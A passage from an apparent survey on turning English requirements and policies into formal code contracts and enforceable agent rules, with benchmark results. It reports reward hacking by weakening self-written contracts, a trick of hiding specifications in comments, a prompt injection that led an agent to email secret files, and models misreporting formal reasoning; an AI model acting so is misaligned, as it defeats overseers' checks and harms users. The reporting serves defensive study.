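Published accuracy figures also depend on whether the benchmark's answers are correct. In temporal logic, the NeuroSTAR project had to remove 48.43% of the benchmark data. A model that scored 80% on the full set could have scored anywhere from 61% to 100% on the remaining 51.57%, depending on where its errors fell. If the faulty answers follow a pattern, a model trained on similar data can raise its score by repeating them.

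The benchmarks for mathematics and logic also have defects, though the studies above found fewer. Kim and colleagues found seven problems with contradictory premises in a set of 203. Both answers to such a problem can be proved from a faithful translation. Zhang and colleagues flagged 18 of their 227 textbook statements as false, undefined or missing context. Excluding these statements narrowed their agent's gap only from 29.5 to 27.8 points, but it narrowed GPT-6 Astra's from 11.0 to 7.2.

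## Translating requirements into code contracts

Suppose a programmer asks for a function that sorts a list of whole numbers, and a model turns the request into the contract "the output is in increasing order". A function that returns an empty list for every input meets this contract. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, it looks like this:

```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (r: seq<int>)
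  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |r| ==> r[i] <= r[j]
{
  r := [];
}
```

The word "ensures" introduces a postcondition, |r| is the length of the result, and ==> means "if … then". The verifier must prove that whenever position i comes before position j, the number at i is no larger than the number at j. The result has length 0, so no i and j satisfy 0 ≤ i < j < 0. An "if … then" statement is true when its "if" part is false, so the proof succeeds.

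The contract is missing a clause that the output contains the same items as the input:

```
  ensures multiset(r) == multiset(a)
```

A multiset records how often each item occurs and ignores the order. The verifier now must prove that an empty multiset equals the multiset of every possible input, which fails for a = [1]. Looser versions of the clause allow wrong outputs. If the output only has to contain the same set of values as the input, a program may turn [3, 1, 3] into [1, 3]. If it must also have the same length, [1, 1, 3] still passes.

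People who ask for a sorted list rarely specify that it must contain the same items as the original, so the model has to add that clause to the contract itself. Contracts are easier to test than theorems because one can try them on programs.

### Scoring a contract with correct and faulty programs

Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, set out a scoring method that several later studies adapted. A program known to be correct must satisfy the postcondition on every test input, since otherwise the postcondition is too strong. Faulty variants of the program, called mutants, should each violate it on at least one test input. For a postcondition Q:

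score(Q) = (number of mutants c with Q(i, c(i)) false for some test input i) ÷ (number of mutants)

Here c(i) is the output of mutant c on input i. The postcondition "true" accepts the correct program and scores 0.

For example, we can test the ordering clause alone on ten faulty sorting functions with one input, [3, 1, 3, 2]. The correct output, [1, 2, 3, 3], satisfies the clause.

| Fault | Output | Ordering clause |
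|---|---|---|
| Returns the input unchanged | [3, 1, 3, 2] | rejects |
| Sorts from largest to smallest | [3, 3, 2, 1] | rejects |
| Reverses the input | [2, 3, 1, 3] | rejects |
| Sorts everything except the last item | [1, 3, 3, 2] | rejects |
| Stops after one pass of bubble sort | [1, 3, 2, 3] | rejects |
| Drops the last item and sorts nothing | [3, 1, 3] | rejects |
| Returns an empty list | [] | accepts |
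| Removes duplicates while sorting | [1, 2, 3] | accepts |
| Loses the smallest item | [2, 3, 3] | accepts |
| Fills the list with the smallest item | [1, 1, 1, 1] | accepts |

The clause rejects six of the ten mutants, so it scores 0.6. It rules out some wrong outputs but is too weak, since it accepts the other four. It would not necessarily catch 60% of the sorting bugs that programmers write, because the score depends on which mutants were chosen. Without the first four rows, the score would be 2 out of 6, or 0.33. If the last four rows were ordering mistakes too, the score would be 1.0, even though the clause would still accept the empty list.

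Rejecting a mutant also shows only that the contract rejects at least one wrong output, as Dai and colleagues point out. The contract may still accept others. For example, the function that drops the last item wrongly turns [1, 2, 3] into [1, 2], and the ordering clause accepts that output.

The four surviving mutants are more useful than the score. All of them lose or replace items, which shows what clause is missing, and adding that clause raises the score to 1.0. But a looser clause, requiring only the same set of values and the same length, also raises it to 1.0, even though it would accept [1, 2, 2, 3] for this input. It gets a perfect score only because none of the mutants tested exposes this gap.

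A low score can also mislead, because some altered programs, or "mutants", are still correct and no faithful contract can reject them. For example, changing < to ≤ in a sorting program often leaves every output the same. Endres and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping only mutants that gave a wrong output on some test. *MutDafny*, a tool that alters Dafny programs by fixed rules, needs no tests, but according to *DafnyCert* (2026) it produces many harmless variants that someone has to sort out by hand. *DafnyCert* adds a procedure for certifying that a contract is weak, since a failed proof of strength may only mean that the verifier could not complete the proof.

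How many mutants a specification catches also depends on where the mutants come from. Endres and colleagues collected natural mistakes by having GPT-3.5 attempt each problem 200 times and keeping the failures, then asked it for 200 more programs with deliberate errors. Postconditions caught fewer of the natural mistakes than of the deliberate ones. This is a reason for caution about *SWE-Proof* (2026), a benchmark of real software issues. Its specifications rejected about 99% of more than 25,000 mutants, but each mutant differed from the correct program at a single point, and the benchmark admitted only specifications that rejected at least 80% of their mutants.

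### From postconditions to full contracts

Endres and colleagues called their task nl2postcond and tested it on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems with English descriptions. When they asked GPT-4 for a full postcondition, 63% of its answers accepted the correct program, and those answers rejected 85% of the mutants on average. When they asked for a simple postcondition covering one aspect of the problem, 77% accepted the correct program, but those answers rejected only 52% of the mutants. Testing against the correct program alone would therefore have favored the weaker postconditions.

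Many of the simple postconditions checked very little. The researchers labelled 900 of them by hand and found that 47% included a check on the type of the result, such as whether it was a whole number. Type checks caught 14% of the natural mistakes on average, while postconditions that equated part of the result with a formula caught 82%. The method still had some practical value, as the generated postconditions caught 64 of 525 historical bugs from Java projects, about one in eight.

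These tests used only inputs the programmer had in mind. Richter and Wehrheim, whose largest-prime-factor example failed at n = 1, also asked models for preconditions, a task they call NL2Contract. They replaced the fixed tests with CrossHair, a tool that searches for inputs on which a Python program breaks its contract. A contract passed if, within 60 seconds, CrossHair found no input on which the correct program broke the contract and no input outside the intended range that the precondition allowed.

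With the older prompt, 86.6% of GPT-5's postconditions passed the fixed tests, but only 13.0% passed CrossHair's search. With the new prompt, the figures were 89.0% and 81.1%. Missing preconditions explain most of the difference. When the researchers added a correct precondition to both sets, the gap shrank to about 10 points. Contracts without a precondition were too strong, as in the prime-factor example.

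Only 29.9% of GPT-5's contracts both passed the search and were strong enough for CrossHair to catch every mutant. Some of the shortfall was due to CrossHair rather than the contracts, since the share rose to 39.5% when the researchers supplied the inputs that exposed each mutant. Finding no counterexample in 60 seconds also isn't a proof, so the 81.1% may be too high.

The system in *Expecto* (Lee and Heo, 2026) formalizes the top-level statement first and leaves its helper definitions in English, then formalizes those one at a time and checks each draft against examples. In one illustration, a problem numbers grid rows from 1, but a draft definition numbers them from 0. An example with a single-cell grid reveals the error while another definition is still in English.

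On the HumanEval problems, 103 of Expecto's 164 specifications accepted the correct outputs and rejected more than half of the wrong ones, compared with 86 and 83 for the two nl2postcond prompts. On 127 harder competition problems, the counts were 59, 24 and 21. For a problem about whether two squares overlap, nl2postcond's contract required only that the answer be "YES" or "NO". Most of Expecto's failed specifications were also too weak. The wrong outputs were correct answers shuffled between inputs, which are probably easier to reject than near misses.

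HumanEval is public, so models may have seen it in training. Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard*, therefore rewrote 40 of its problems with new twists and wrote the correct conditions by hand. They illustrate the two kinds of error with a function that returns the largest number in a list. A postcondition that also requires the result to be at least 0 is too strong, because it rejects −2 for [−5, −2, −10]. One that requires the result to be at least as large as every item, but doesn't require it to be in the list, is too weak, because it accepts 20 for [5, 2, 10].

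All 24 models in the study failed one task, which was to find the string with the longest run of a repeated letter. The best answers passed 93% of the tests but wrongly counted repeated digits too. The ranking is out of date, since the newest models tested were from the generation of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, but a finding about the tests should last longer. The researchers' handwritten tests exercised every branch of the correct programs, yet adding automatically generated tests showed that 32 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's postconditions that had passed (9.6%) were wrong.

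### Testing contracts with competitors' hacks

Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, took difficult tests from Codeforces, a programming competition site. Once a competitor's program has passed the official tests, rivals can try to break it with a "hack", an input chosen to make it fail. The precondition should reject any hack that the site rejects as invalid, and the postcondition should reject any wrong answer that a program gives to a valid hack. The researchers combined hacks with official tests for 581 problems, averaging about 234 tests per problem.

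The researchers use a simplified example to show the four ways a contract can go wrong. The task is to find the first position of a number k in a sorted list, counting from 0, or to return −1 if k isn't there.

| Test | Faithful contract | Mistake in the contract | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid input: [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] | accepts | Requires each item to be larger than the one before | Too weak: no guarantee for lists with repeats |
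| Invalid input: [3, 2, 3] | rejects | Checks only the list's length | Too strong: programs must handle unsorted lists |
| Correct output: −1 when k = 24 | accepts | Allows only positions in the list | Too strong: correct programs fail |
| Wrong output: 3 when k = 20 | rejects | Allows any position that holds k | Too weak: programs may return a later match |

The contracts are for Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. They are logical formulas, which a computer can't ordinarily run, so the researchers extended a tool that compiles them into Rust. For each test case, Verus tries to prove that the contract accepts or rejects it. If Verus can prove neither, the researchers run the compiled contract to get the result. This method needs no reference contract or judge.

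Each model worked as an agent with access to Verus and was limited to $2.50 and 75 minutes per problem. It could see three sample tests, all of which the contract should accept.

| Model | Passes all tests (%) | Passes the tests it should accept (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8 | 82.4 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 57.8 | 76.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.1 | 58.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5 | 29.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24.3 | 31.8 |
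| GLM-5.1 | 21.5 | 24.8 |

The columns differ because some contracts accept everything they should but also accept an invalid input or a wrong output. This happened on nearly a fifth of problems for GPT-5.3 Codex, and a benchmark that used only correct examples would have counted those contracts as successes. The last three models scored low because many of their contracts didn't compile. All six models predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which made far fewer errors than older systems on Lean statements, so current models would probably do better here too.

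The researchers also had GPT-5.3 Codex judge its own contracts. It approved 49 (25.7%) of the 191 that compiled but failed a test. A different model might judge them better, since a model that misreads a problem once may well misread it again. The true share of missed errors could be higher, because the 191 include only contracts whose errors the tests exposed.

A model can understand a problem well enough to solve it and still write a wrong contract for it. GPT-5.3 Codex wrote wrong contracts for 187 problems that had one correct answer per input and for which the researchers also had its Python programs. It had solved 153 of them (81.8%) in Python. Describing a correct answer can be harder than computing one, and the unfamiliar notation must account for some of the failures. Newer models tend to pick up notation, so I wouldn't assume the whole gap is permanent.

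### Errors in the benchmarks' own specifications

In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) collected 12,504 formal specifications in Dafny, Verus and Lean and had models write programs that provably met them. They then inspected five randomly chosen successes for each language and source, at most about 125 files in total. Roughly 9% of the inspected specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations. About a quarter of the inspected programs were therefore proved to meet a specification that did not match the original task.

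These percentages don't measure how often models mistranslate English. Much of the translation in this benchmark was from one formal language to another, and several of the weak Verus specifications no longer matched their Dafny originals. Weak specifications were probably also overrepresented, because the sample included only successes and a weak specification is easier to satisfy.

Bursuc and colleagues traced part of the problem to human-written specifications that didn't fully capture their English descriptions. Lahiri also reports human errors, in a set of Dafny contracts that experts had graded by hand. Automated scoring found five errors that the graders had missed. Three contracts had the wrong grade, and two were inconsistent because of copy-and-paste mistakes.

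### When verified code earns the reward

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding its better outputs. A verifier is an appealing source of these rewards because it checks a program against its contract on every input. But if the model also writes the contract, it can earn the reward by writing one that requires less of the program.

Suppose half of a model's sorting attempts include both clauses of the contract, and 30% of those verify. The other half include only the ordering clause, and 90% of those verify. Out of 100 attempts, 15 with the full contract and 45 with the weak one earn a reward. If the model learns to imitate its rewarded attempts, 75% of its next contracts will be weak, and 90% will be after another round, even if the model never intends to cheat.

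One defence is to fix the contract in advance. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), an audit rejects any answer that alters the specification or assumes what it should prove, even if the verifier accepts it. Training with this audit in the reward raised the share of new code-generation tasks whose answers verified from 66.1% to 93.5% on one benchmark and from 56.3% to 100% on SWE-Proof. Bursuc and colleagues also guarded against a model hiding the specification from the verifier by opening a comment before it and closing the comment afterwards, though no model tried this.

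This kind of audit protects weak specifications just as it protects good ones. When Bursuc and colleagues' models were given weak Dafny specifications, they produced trivial solutions, which was correct under the rules. Once a model's programs pass verification on every task, any remaining mistakes in their behaviour come from the specifications.

A simple way to look for such specifications is to test them with trivial programs, such as ones that return an empty list, zero or the input unchanged. If any of these verifies, someone should review the contract. For example, the program that returns an empty list satisfies a contract that only requires the output to be in order. The check would miss the contract that requires the same set of values and the same length, because no program that simple satisfies it.

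A contract that a trivial program satisfies may still be correct. For example, a function that does nothing meets the deletion contract {true} delete(r) {removed(r) → approved(r)}. A search can find this program, but the contract's author must decide whether to allow it or rule it out by adding the reverse condition, approved(r) → removed(r).

*SpecAgent* (2026) describes a more general probe, in which the verifier must prove, from the contract alone, that two calls to a function with the same input return equal results. The ordering clause alone fails, since [] and [1] are both in order. The full sorting contract should pass, because a list of numbers has only one sorted arrangement. The probe gives false alarms for tasks with several right answers, such as finding any route between two towns. It also can't detect a contract that allows only a wrong answer, such as one that sorts from largest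 to smallest.

The reward can also favour stronger contracts. *SpecRL* prepares a set of outputs that the program cannot produce and rewards the model according to the share its specification rejects. This removes the advantage of writing "ensures true", but specifications are still judged against the program as written, including any bugs.

### The case for studying intent separately

Lahiri argues that turning what users want into checkable specifications deserves its own research programme, which he calls intent formalization. Models now write code faster than people can review it, and verifiers cannot check it without a specification. He distinguishes intent formalization from autoformalization, which he takes to mean the faithful translation of a complete text. A request to a programmer is rarely complete, so a faithful translation would leave the same gaps.

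He doesn't think every project needs a full contract. He describes a range of options, from a few tests, to assertions that a program checks as it runs, to contracts that a verifier proves for all inputs. The most formal option is a specialised language in which the specification is detailed enough to generate the program. One such system has produced verified parsers for 20 network data formats. For ordinary code, a few tests of the ambiguous points, which the user can approve or reject, may be enough.

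Because only the user knows the intent, every score above uses a correct program, a set of correct answers or a handwritten contract as a substitute for it. Lahiri's own method needs only examples, so a developer can test a contract before writing any code. The contract should accept each correct output and reject altered versions of it. The developer still has to know the correct outputs, and the altered ones have to resemble mistakes that people and models make.

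The evidence also comes mostly from small, self-contained functions. Lahiri lists programs with side effects, shared data and simultaneous operations among the open problems, and it isn't obvious what a postcondition for some of them would look like. Agarwal and colleagues' problems each fit in a single file. A larger program needs many contracts. If each of 20 contracts had an independent 95% chance of being faithful, all 20 would be faithful only 36% of the time. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, and these studies don't measure how they combine.

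Most programming work changes existing code. A request to "add caching" describes only the new behaviour, but the user also expects everything else to stay the same. That part of the intent is in the old code, its tests and its contracts, some of which may be wrong. None of the benchmarks above that start from English descriptions test whether a model can tell which old behaviours the user wants to keep.

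## Translating written policies into enforceable rules

Turning a staff handbook or refund policy into rules that software can enforce raises problems that mostly don't arise with theorems or sorting functions. A policy covers everything a group of people may do, rather than one function as a code contract does, and its author wrote it for readers who would fill the gaps with common sense.

A policy may state a rule in one place and its exception in another. Page 3 may let supervisors approve deletions, and page 40 may forbid anyone to delete a record needed for a court case. In ordinary logic, new information never cancels a conclusion that already followed, so the rule from page 3 would have to list every exception from the start. *Policy-as-logic for robust reasoning over rules* (2026) instead has a model translate policies into answer set programs, a type of logic program in which a conclusion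 can hold by default and lapse when an exception applies. The paper warns that the translation doesn't guarantee complete coverage, and some of its test policies had known gaps. Mazza and Levi (2026) note in *SCOPE* that one overlooked clause is enough to cause a false alarm or let a breach through.

Policies also use terms that they never define. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how common this is in the instruction files that programmers write for coding agents. It found 1,361 statements in 64 popular software projects that require, forbid or set conditions on the agent's actions. Software could observe whether the agent complied with 1,127 of these, but for 73.6% of the 1,127, the text alone didn't identify the files or commands involved. For example, "Run the full test suite before committing" is clear to anyone on the project, but an enforceable rule needs the actual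 command. A model classified the statements, and people checked a sample of 100.

### Whether an omission opens or closes access

When no rule mentions a request, an enforcement system refuses it under default deny and allows it under default permit. Suppose the office with the deletion rule adds a second rule: *Nobody may delete a record under legal hold*, meaning a record that a court case requires the office to keep. The harm from omitting part of a rule in translation then depends on the default and on the kind of rule.

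| What the translator leaves out | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|
| The rule permitting approved deletions, under default deny | The agent can't delete anything | Too strong |
| The rule forbidding unapproved deletions, under default permit | The agent can delete any record not on hold | Too weak |
| The legal-hold rule, under either default | The agent can delete held records if a supervisor approves | Too weak |
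| "Supervisor", in the permitting rule | Anyone's approval is enough | Too weak |
| "Under legal hold", in the forbidding rule | Nobody can delete anything | Too strong |

Default deny is therefore only partial protection. If the translator forgets a permission, the system refuses requests it should allow, and somebody will complain. Default deny doesn't help when the translator leaves out an exception to a permission or one of the permission's conditions.

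Missing data can open or close access too. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, write policies for AI agents in Datalog, a database language whose rules derive new facts from stored ones. If the rules derive "Deny" for an action, the system blocks it. If they derive only "Allow", the action goes ahead, and if they derive neither, the default applies. Datalog treats any fact it can't find or derive as false. One of their example rules is:

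Deny(a) :- ProtectedAPICall(a), not HasApproval(a).

The symbol ":-" means "if", and the comma means "and". If the system loses the record of an approval, this rule blocks a legitimate call. If the system fails to record that the call is protected, the rule never applies, and the call goes through because calls are permitted by default. Neither case produces an error message.

### From a document to running rules

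Palumbo and colleagues also describe a pipeline for translating English policies, and the office's two rules can serve to show each step.

**Numbered requirements.** A model splits the document into separate requirements, each with a single condition for allowing, refusing or altering an action:

1. The agent may delete a record if a supervisor has approved that deletion beforehand.
2. Nobody may delete a record under legal hold.

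This step is already a translation, because it changes the original "only if" to "if". The restriction expressed by "only" now depends on default deny, as it did in the Cedar version, and will be lost if someone later runs the same rules under default permit.

The rules need a fixed set of names for actors, actions and resources. *PolicyKG* (2026) reports that a model writing rules straight from the text invents properties that the institution's data doesn't contain, so the rules apply to nothing. It also found that the model confuses duties, permissions and prohibitions, and changes its names from one run to the next. *PolicyKG*'s pipeline labels each sentence as an obligation, a permission, a prohibition or no rule before it writes the logic. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) use a program to generate these names from the agent's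 tool definitions, so that Cedar's checker can reject invented ones.

A rule can use a name that exists but is the wrong one. If the office's database stores supervisors as "line_manager", a rule that looks for "supervisor" will never match, and it will fail without raising an error. Palumbo and colleagues' pipeline therefore works out such details from recorded runs of the agent and lists its assumptions beside the rules.

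**Rules.** The model then writes Datalog, and each rule cites the requirement it came from:

Allow(a) :- Delete(a, r), Approval(v, r), BySupervisor(v), Before(v, a). (requirement 1)

Deny(a) :- Delete(a, r), LegalHold(r). (requirement 2)

Palumbo and colleagues check coverage and faithfulness separately. Coverage means that each requirement has at least one rule. Faithfulness, in their narrower sense, means that each rule is justified by the requirement it cites. If the model omits the legal-hold rule, the remaining rule is still faithful in this sense, but coverage fails. If the model instead drops the condition "BySupervisor(v)", coverage is perfect because both requirements still have a rule, and both rules still cite a requirement, but people who aren't supervisors, such as interns, can approve deletions.

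A program can check that the citations are complete. To check faithfulness, the pipeline uses blind back-translation: a model describes each rule in English without seeing the original requirement, and the description is then compared with the requirement. Comparing rules one at a time can miss errors in how they combine. For example, both office rules would pass even if the system let permissions override prohibitions, and a supervisor could then approve the deletion of a held record.

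**Enforcement outside the model.** A separate program, called a monitor, intercepts each action before it takes effect, looks up the relevant facts and applies the rules. The agent can't change the monitor's decision by arguing. In one of Palumbo and colleagues' tests, a document contained hidden instructions to email secret files to an outsider. An agent built on GPT-4.1-mini, with a warning in its prompt, sent the files in all five trials. It sent them in none of the trials under any of the three configurations that enforced Datalog rules.

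The guarantee holds only if every relevant action passes through the monitor, the facts are true, and the policy matches what its author wanted. Zheng and colleagues show that the first condition can easily fail. A monitor that checks an agent's tool calls won't detect a commit inside a script that the agent wrote earlier, so they enforce their rules in the operating system.

None of these methods can handle conditions that only a reader can judge. Mazza and Levi handle such conditions by compiling a policy into narrow questions that a small model answers and ordinary code that counts, compares and combines the answers. During development, another model searches for cases where the program departs from the policy. A strong model labels those cases, and people label only a small starting set, so the final program largely reflects one model's reading of the policy. Mazza and Levi acknowledge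 that their method gives up formal guarantees to handle policies that no solver accepts.

### Access control, one sentence at a time

Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026), in *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*, report the most detailed measurements. They translated 714 sentences from public documents about a health-records system, a course-registration system and a conference system into a policy graph. In the graph, permissions link groups of users to groups of resources, and a permission on a group covers everything inside it. For each sentence, the model fills in a template that states who may, must or must not do what, to which resource and under which condition, and an ordinary program then converts the templates into the graph.

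The researchers also forced the model's output to fit the template. This raised the share of outputs that could be converted from 95.5% to 100%, but the share that exactly matched a reference translation rose only from 44.1% to 44.5%.

Exact matching is a harsh test, since it counts "appointment_detail" and "appointment_details" as different resources. Human annotators don't fully agree either. In earlier work on the same sentences, two annotators reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.84 (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance) on the type of rule, such as permission or prohibition. Agreement on the full rule, with its actor, resource and condition, would presumably be lower.

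Habib and colleagues therefore compared each output with its sentence, with help from a language model and without knowing which system had produced the output. They counted 95.7% as faithful, compared with 83.9% to 90.3% for four other methods. The 95.7% includes outputs with minor problems, such as a resource name that is too general. In a permission, a name that is too general grants extra access, so some of these outputs permit more than the sentence does. Only 77.0% of outputs had no problems. The share that permits exactly what the sentence permits is probably between 77.0% and 95.7%.

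The most worrying error of this kind is a permission widened to a parent resource. For example, the source sentence lets a user see a patient's medical identifier, but the rule grants access to the whole patient record. The graph is still well formed. Of 120 widened permissions that an earlier project had inserted into correct graphs, tests of the graph's structure found 11. A check of meaning found 109. In this check, each rule is written in plain English and a model is asked whether the source sentence states it. The check also flagged 2.3% of 610 unaltered permissions.

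Real mistakes were a little harder to find. Together with a few simple rules, the check sent 75 of the 714 sentences to a person, including 26 of the 31 that the researchers had marked as errors and 25 that were fine. It missed five errors, including three of the four in which the rule had lost a condition. These numbers are tiny, but the weakness has a plausible explanation. If a sentence says that students can register until registration closes, and the rule says only that students can register, a judge may well agree that the sentence states the rule.

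Conditions can also be lost after the model has finished. The Policy Machine, software from the US standards institute NIST that enforces these graphs, can't check conditions, so the ordinary export grants conditional permissions whether or not their conditions are met. This gives too much access for 98 of 715 permissions (13.7%). Habib and colleagues recommend a stricter export that leaves those permissions out, so that the software refuses the requests and the application has to check the condition itself.

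They sent 390 access requests to the Policy Machine under each export and got the expected answer every time, even though the two exports produce different answers for 23 of the requests. The expected answers came from the translated rules, not the English sentences, so the test checked whether the Policy Machine enforced the rules but not whether the rules matched the sentences. Administrators who inherit a cloud policy have the opposite problem of working out what it permits. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025) address this with computed summaries in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*.

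### Contracts and the assumptions nobody writes down

Legal texts depend even more on what the reader already knows. Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, studied this with ContractNLI, a collection built from 607 real non-disclosure agreements. Each example pairs a passage P from an agreement with a claim H about it. The original labels record whether a reader would say that the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers relabelled 400 examples by a strict logical test:

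- P entails H if "P and not H" is impossible.
- P contradicts H if "P and H" is impossible.
- Everything else is neutral.

Under this test, 71 examples moved from entailment to neutral. In one of them, the passage says that the recipient shall use confidential information "solely for the purpose for which it was disclosed", and the claim is that the recipient may not use it for purposes other than those stated in the agreement. The claim follows only if the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure, and the passage doesn't say that it does, though a lawyer might accept the claim anyway.

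Other cases are debatable. One passage covers all information "regardless of the way or form in which it is disclosed or recorded", and the researchers labelled the claim that this may include spoken information as neutral. Many readers would say that speech is obviously a way of disclosing information. The two annotators agreed on 81.0% of labels (kappa 0.627), and a logician settled their disagreements, most of which were about whether a claim was entailed or neutral. There may be no correct answer about which assumptions a contract's reader is entitled to make, in which case some of these examples have no single correct formalization.

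Five models then translated the passages and claims into first-order logic. They were explicitly told to write down any assumptions from the legal context. Z3, a program that checks whether a set of formulas can all be true together, classified each pair. For comparison, the model that translated the pair also classified it from the formulas and, separately, from the English alone.

| Model | Model reads the English (%) | Model reads the formulas (%) | Solver reads the formulas (%) |
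|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1 | 83.0 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0 | 65.3 | 60.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1 | 69.1 | 48.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 68.4 | 64.2 | 45.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9 | 58.6 | 42.1 |

Always giving the most common answer would score 48%. Every model scored higher than the solver did on that model's formulas. Some of the solver's failures came from faulty code, but often the formulas left out a necessary assumption that the model had used without stating it. Models also reported classifications that contradicted the solver's results, as if they had done the formal reasoning. *Know Your Limits* concludes that the translations failed to recover the assumptions they needed, even with explicit prompting.

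An enforcement program has only the formulas, so the last column is the relevant one for policies. What a missing assumption does in practice depends on the default. Suppose the deletion rule never says that a deputy counts as a supervisor while the supervisor is on leave. With a permitting rule and default deny, the agent can't act on the deputy's approval. An invented assumption is more dangerous, since a model that adds "managers are supervisors" on its own widens the permission. These models are no longer the strongest, and newer ones would probably write better formulas, but they would face the same disagreement about which assumptions to include. (A study of Texas statutes, which comes up later, looks for changes of meaning in law by a round trip.)

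Amazon sells a service, Bedrock's Automated Reasoning checks, that formalizes policy documents. *VERAFI* (Akinfaderin and Subramanian, 2026) attributes the method to Bayless and colleagues (2025). A model turns a policy into rules in SMT-LIB, the standard input language for solvers like Z3, and each rule comes with an English version.

Akinfaderin and Subramanian, who work at Amazon Web Services, applied it to accounting standards and securities regulations. They then put the resulting rules into an agent's prompt as guidance, which the agent could ignore because no solver enforced them. The agent's accuracy on financial questions rose by 4.3 percentage points, to 94.7%. This result doesn't show whether the rules match the regulations.

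### Why a high block rate is weak evidence

Mondl and colleagues tested their Cedar pipeline on MedAgentBench, a benchmark in which agents read and update electronic medical records. The benchmark has no safety policy of its own, so they gave the pipeline the full text of an 88-rule policy from earlier research. GPT-5.2 had drafted that policy, which was then extended through a hazard analysis, and the earlier researchers had hand-coded 23 of its rules. In the pipeline, Gemini 3 Pro wrote the Cedar rules, Cedar's own tools checked for syntax errors, contradictions and rules with no effect, and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether the rules matched the text.

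They then replayed recorded runs of agents and counted how many the rules would have blocked. The table covers runs in which the agent tried to write to a record. "Ordinary" tasks are the benchmark's normal ones, and "adversarial" tasks try to manipulate the agent into breaking the policy. The last column gives the score of a single rule that forbids all writing, which is not from the study.

| Tasks | Agent's tools | Runs with a write | Blocked by the generated rules | Blocked by "no writing" |
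|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Raw web requests | 89 | 89 | 89 |
| Ordinary | Typed tools | 84 | 79 | 84 |
| Ordinary | Typed tools with the 23 hand-coded rules | 86 | 85 | 86 |
| Adversarial | Raw web requests | 34 | 34 | 34 |
| Adversarial | Typed tools | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| Adversarial | Typed tools with the 23 hand-coded rules | 32 | 32 | 32 |

The generated rules blocked 253 of the 259 runs that tried to write on ordinary tasks and all 99 on adversarial ones. The useless rule does slightly better by this measure. The generated rules also blocked runs that never tried to write. With typed tools on ordinary tasks, they blocked 173 of 300 runs, and only 79 of those tried to write.

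Mondl and colleagues read the high rates as a sign of broader coverage. The runs governed by the 23 hand-coded rules had no recorded violations of those rules, so any further blocks must concern something else, perhaps the other 65 rules. They could be right. The two rules from the written policy that fired most often, 416 times each, require the agent to restate the patient's identity and to obtain confirmation before writing. If the recorded agents never did these things, the blocks were correct.

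But the same numbers would appear if the rules could never be satisfied, for instance because the request has no field that records a confirmation. Replaying runs in which the agent did restate the patient's identity and get confirmation would show whether the rules allow them. The study measured coverage, not whether agents could still do their work, although it does warn that developers end up disabling policies that are too narrow.

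The block counts also mix two sources. Of the 29 blocking rules that fired, only 15 came from the written policy. Claude Opus 4.7 transcribed the other 14 into Cedar from the code of the earlier researchers' tools. The list of rules that fired also includes one named "default_allow". If it is the general permission its name suggests, it cancels Cedar's default deny, and access stays open wherever the pipeline missed part of the 88 rules. Mondl and colleagues describe their system as failing closed, but this refers to errors in the policy engine, which a missing rule doesn't cause.

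### A policy that agreed with every recorded decision

Palumbo and colleagues did test whether legitimate actions got through. They ran their pipeline five times on a fictional airline's customer-service rules from the τ²-Bench benchmark, producing a Datalog policy each time. A judge model read the English policy and labelled every decision in recordings of ten tasks. The pipeline then revised the rules until they matched the judge's labels, except for any labels the pipeline ruled mistaken. The judge and the translator were the same underlying model, so a misreading they shared would not show up as a disagreement.

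All five policies reached full agreement. The researchers then enforced each one on three new tasks, with five trials per task, and compared the results with those of a policy they had written by hand.

| Policy | Successful trials out of 15 |
|---|---|
| Translation 1 | 14 |
| Translation 2 | 15 |
| Translation 3 | 15 |
| Translation 4 | 13 |
| Translation 5 | 10 |
| Written by hand | 15 |

Five more translations, from an earlier version of the pipeline, did somewhat worse on average, and the weakest of the ten completed 8 of its 15 trials.

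Seven of the eight failures in the table were blocked cancellations on the same task. In the airline's policy, a customer may cancel if the booking is in business class, if the airline cancelled the flight, if the booking is less than 24 hours old, or if the customer has insurance and a covered reason such as illness. With a letter for each condition, that is:

B ∨ A ∨ H ∨ (I ∧ C)

where ∨ means "or". The faulty translations required a reason for every cancellation, or required the customer's latest message to confirm it. Palumbo and colleagues identify the first as the main defect. One formula with that defect is:

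C ∧ (B ∨ A ∨ H ∨ I)

The five conditions can be true or false in 32 combinations. The airline's rule permits cancellation in 29 of them, while the faulty rule permits it in only 15. The faulty rule never permits a cancellation that the airline's rule forbids, but it denies cancellation to a business-class passenger whose plans have changed. It includes every condition from the source but has brackets in the wrong place, so a check for missing terms would not catch the mistake.

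The judge could not have caught the error, because the recordings contained only three decisions about cancellation and the correct answer to all three was no. A rule that forbids every cancellation would have matched the judge's answers just as well. The medical-records test had the same gap, but here somebody ran the missing cases and found the error.

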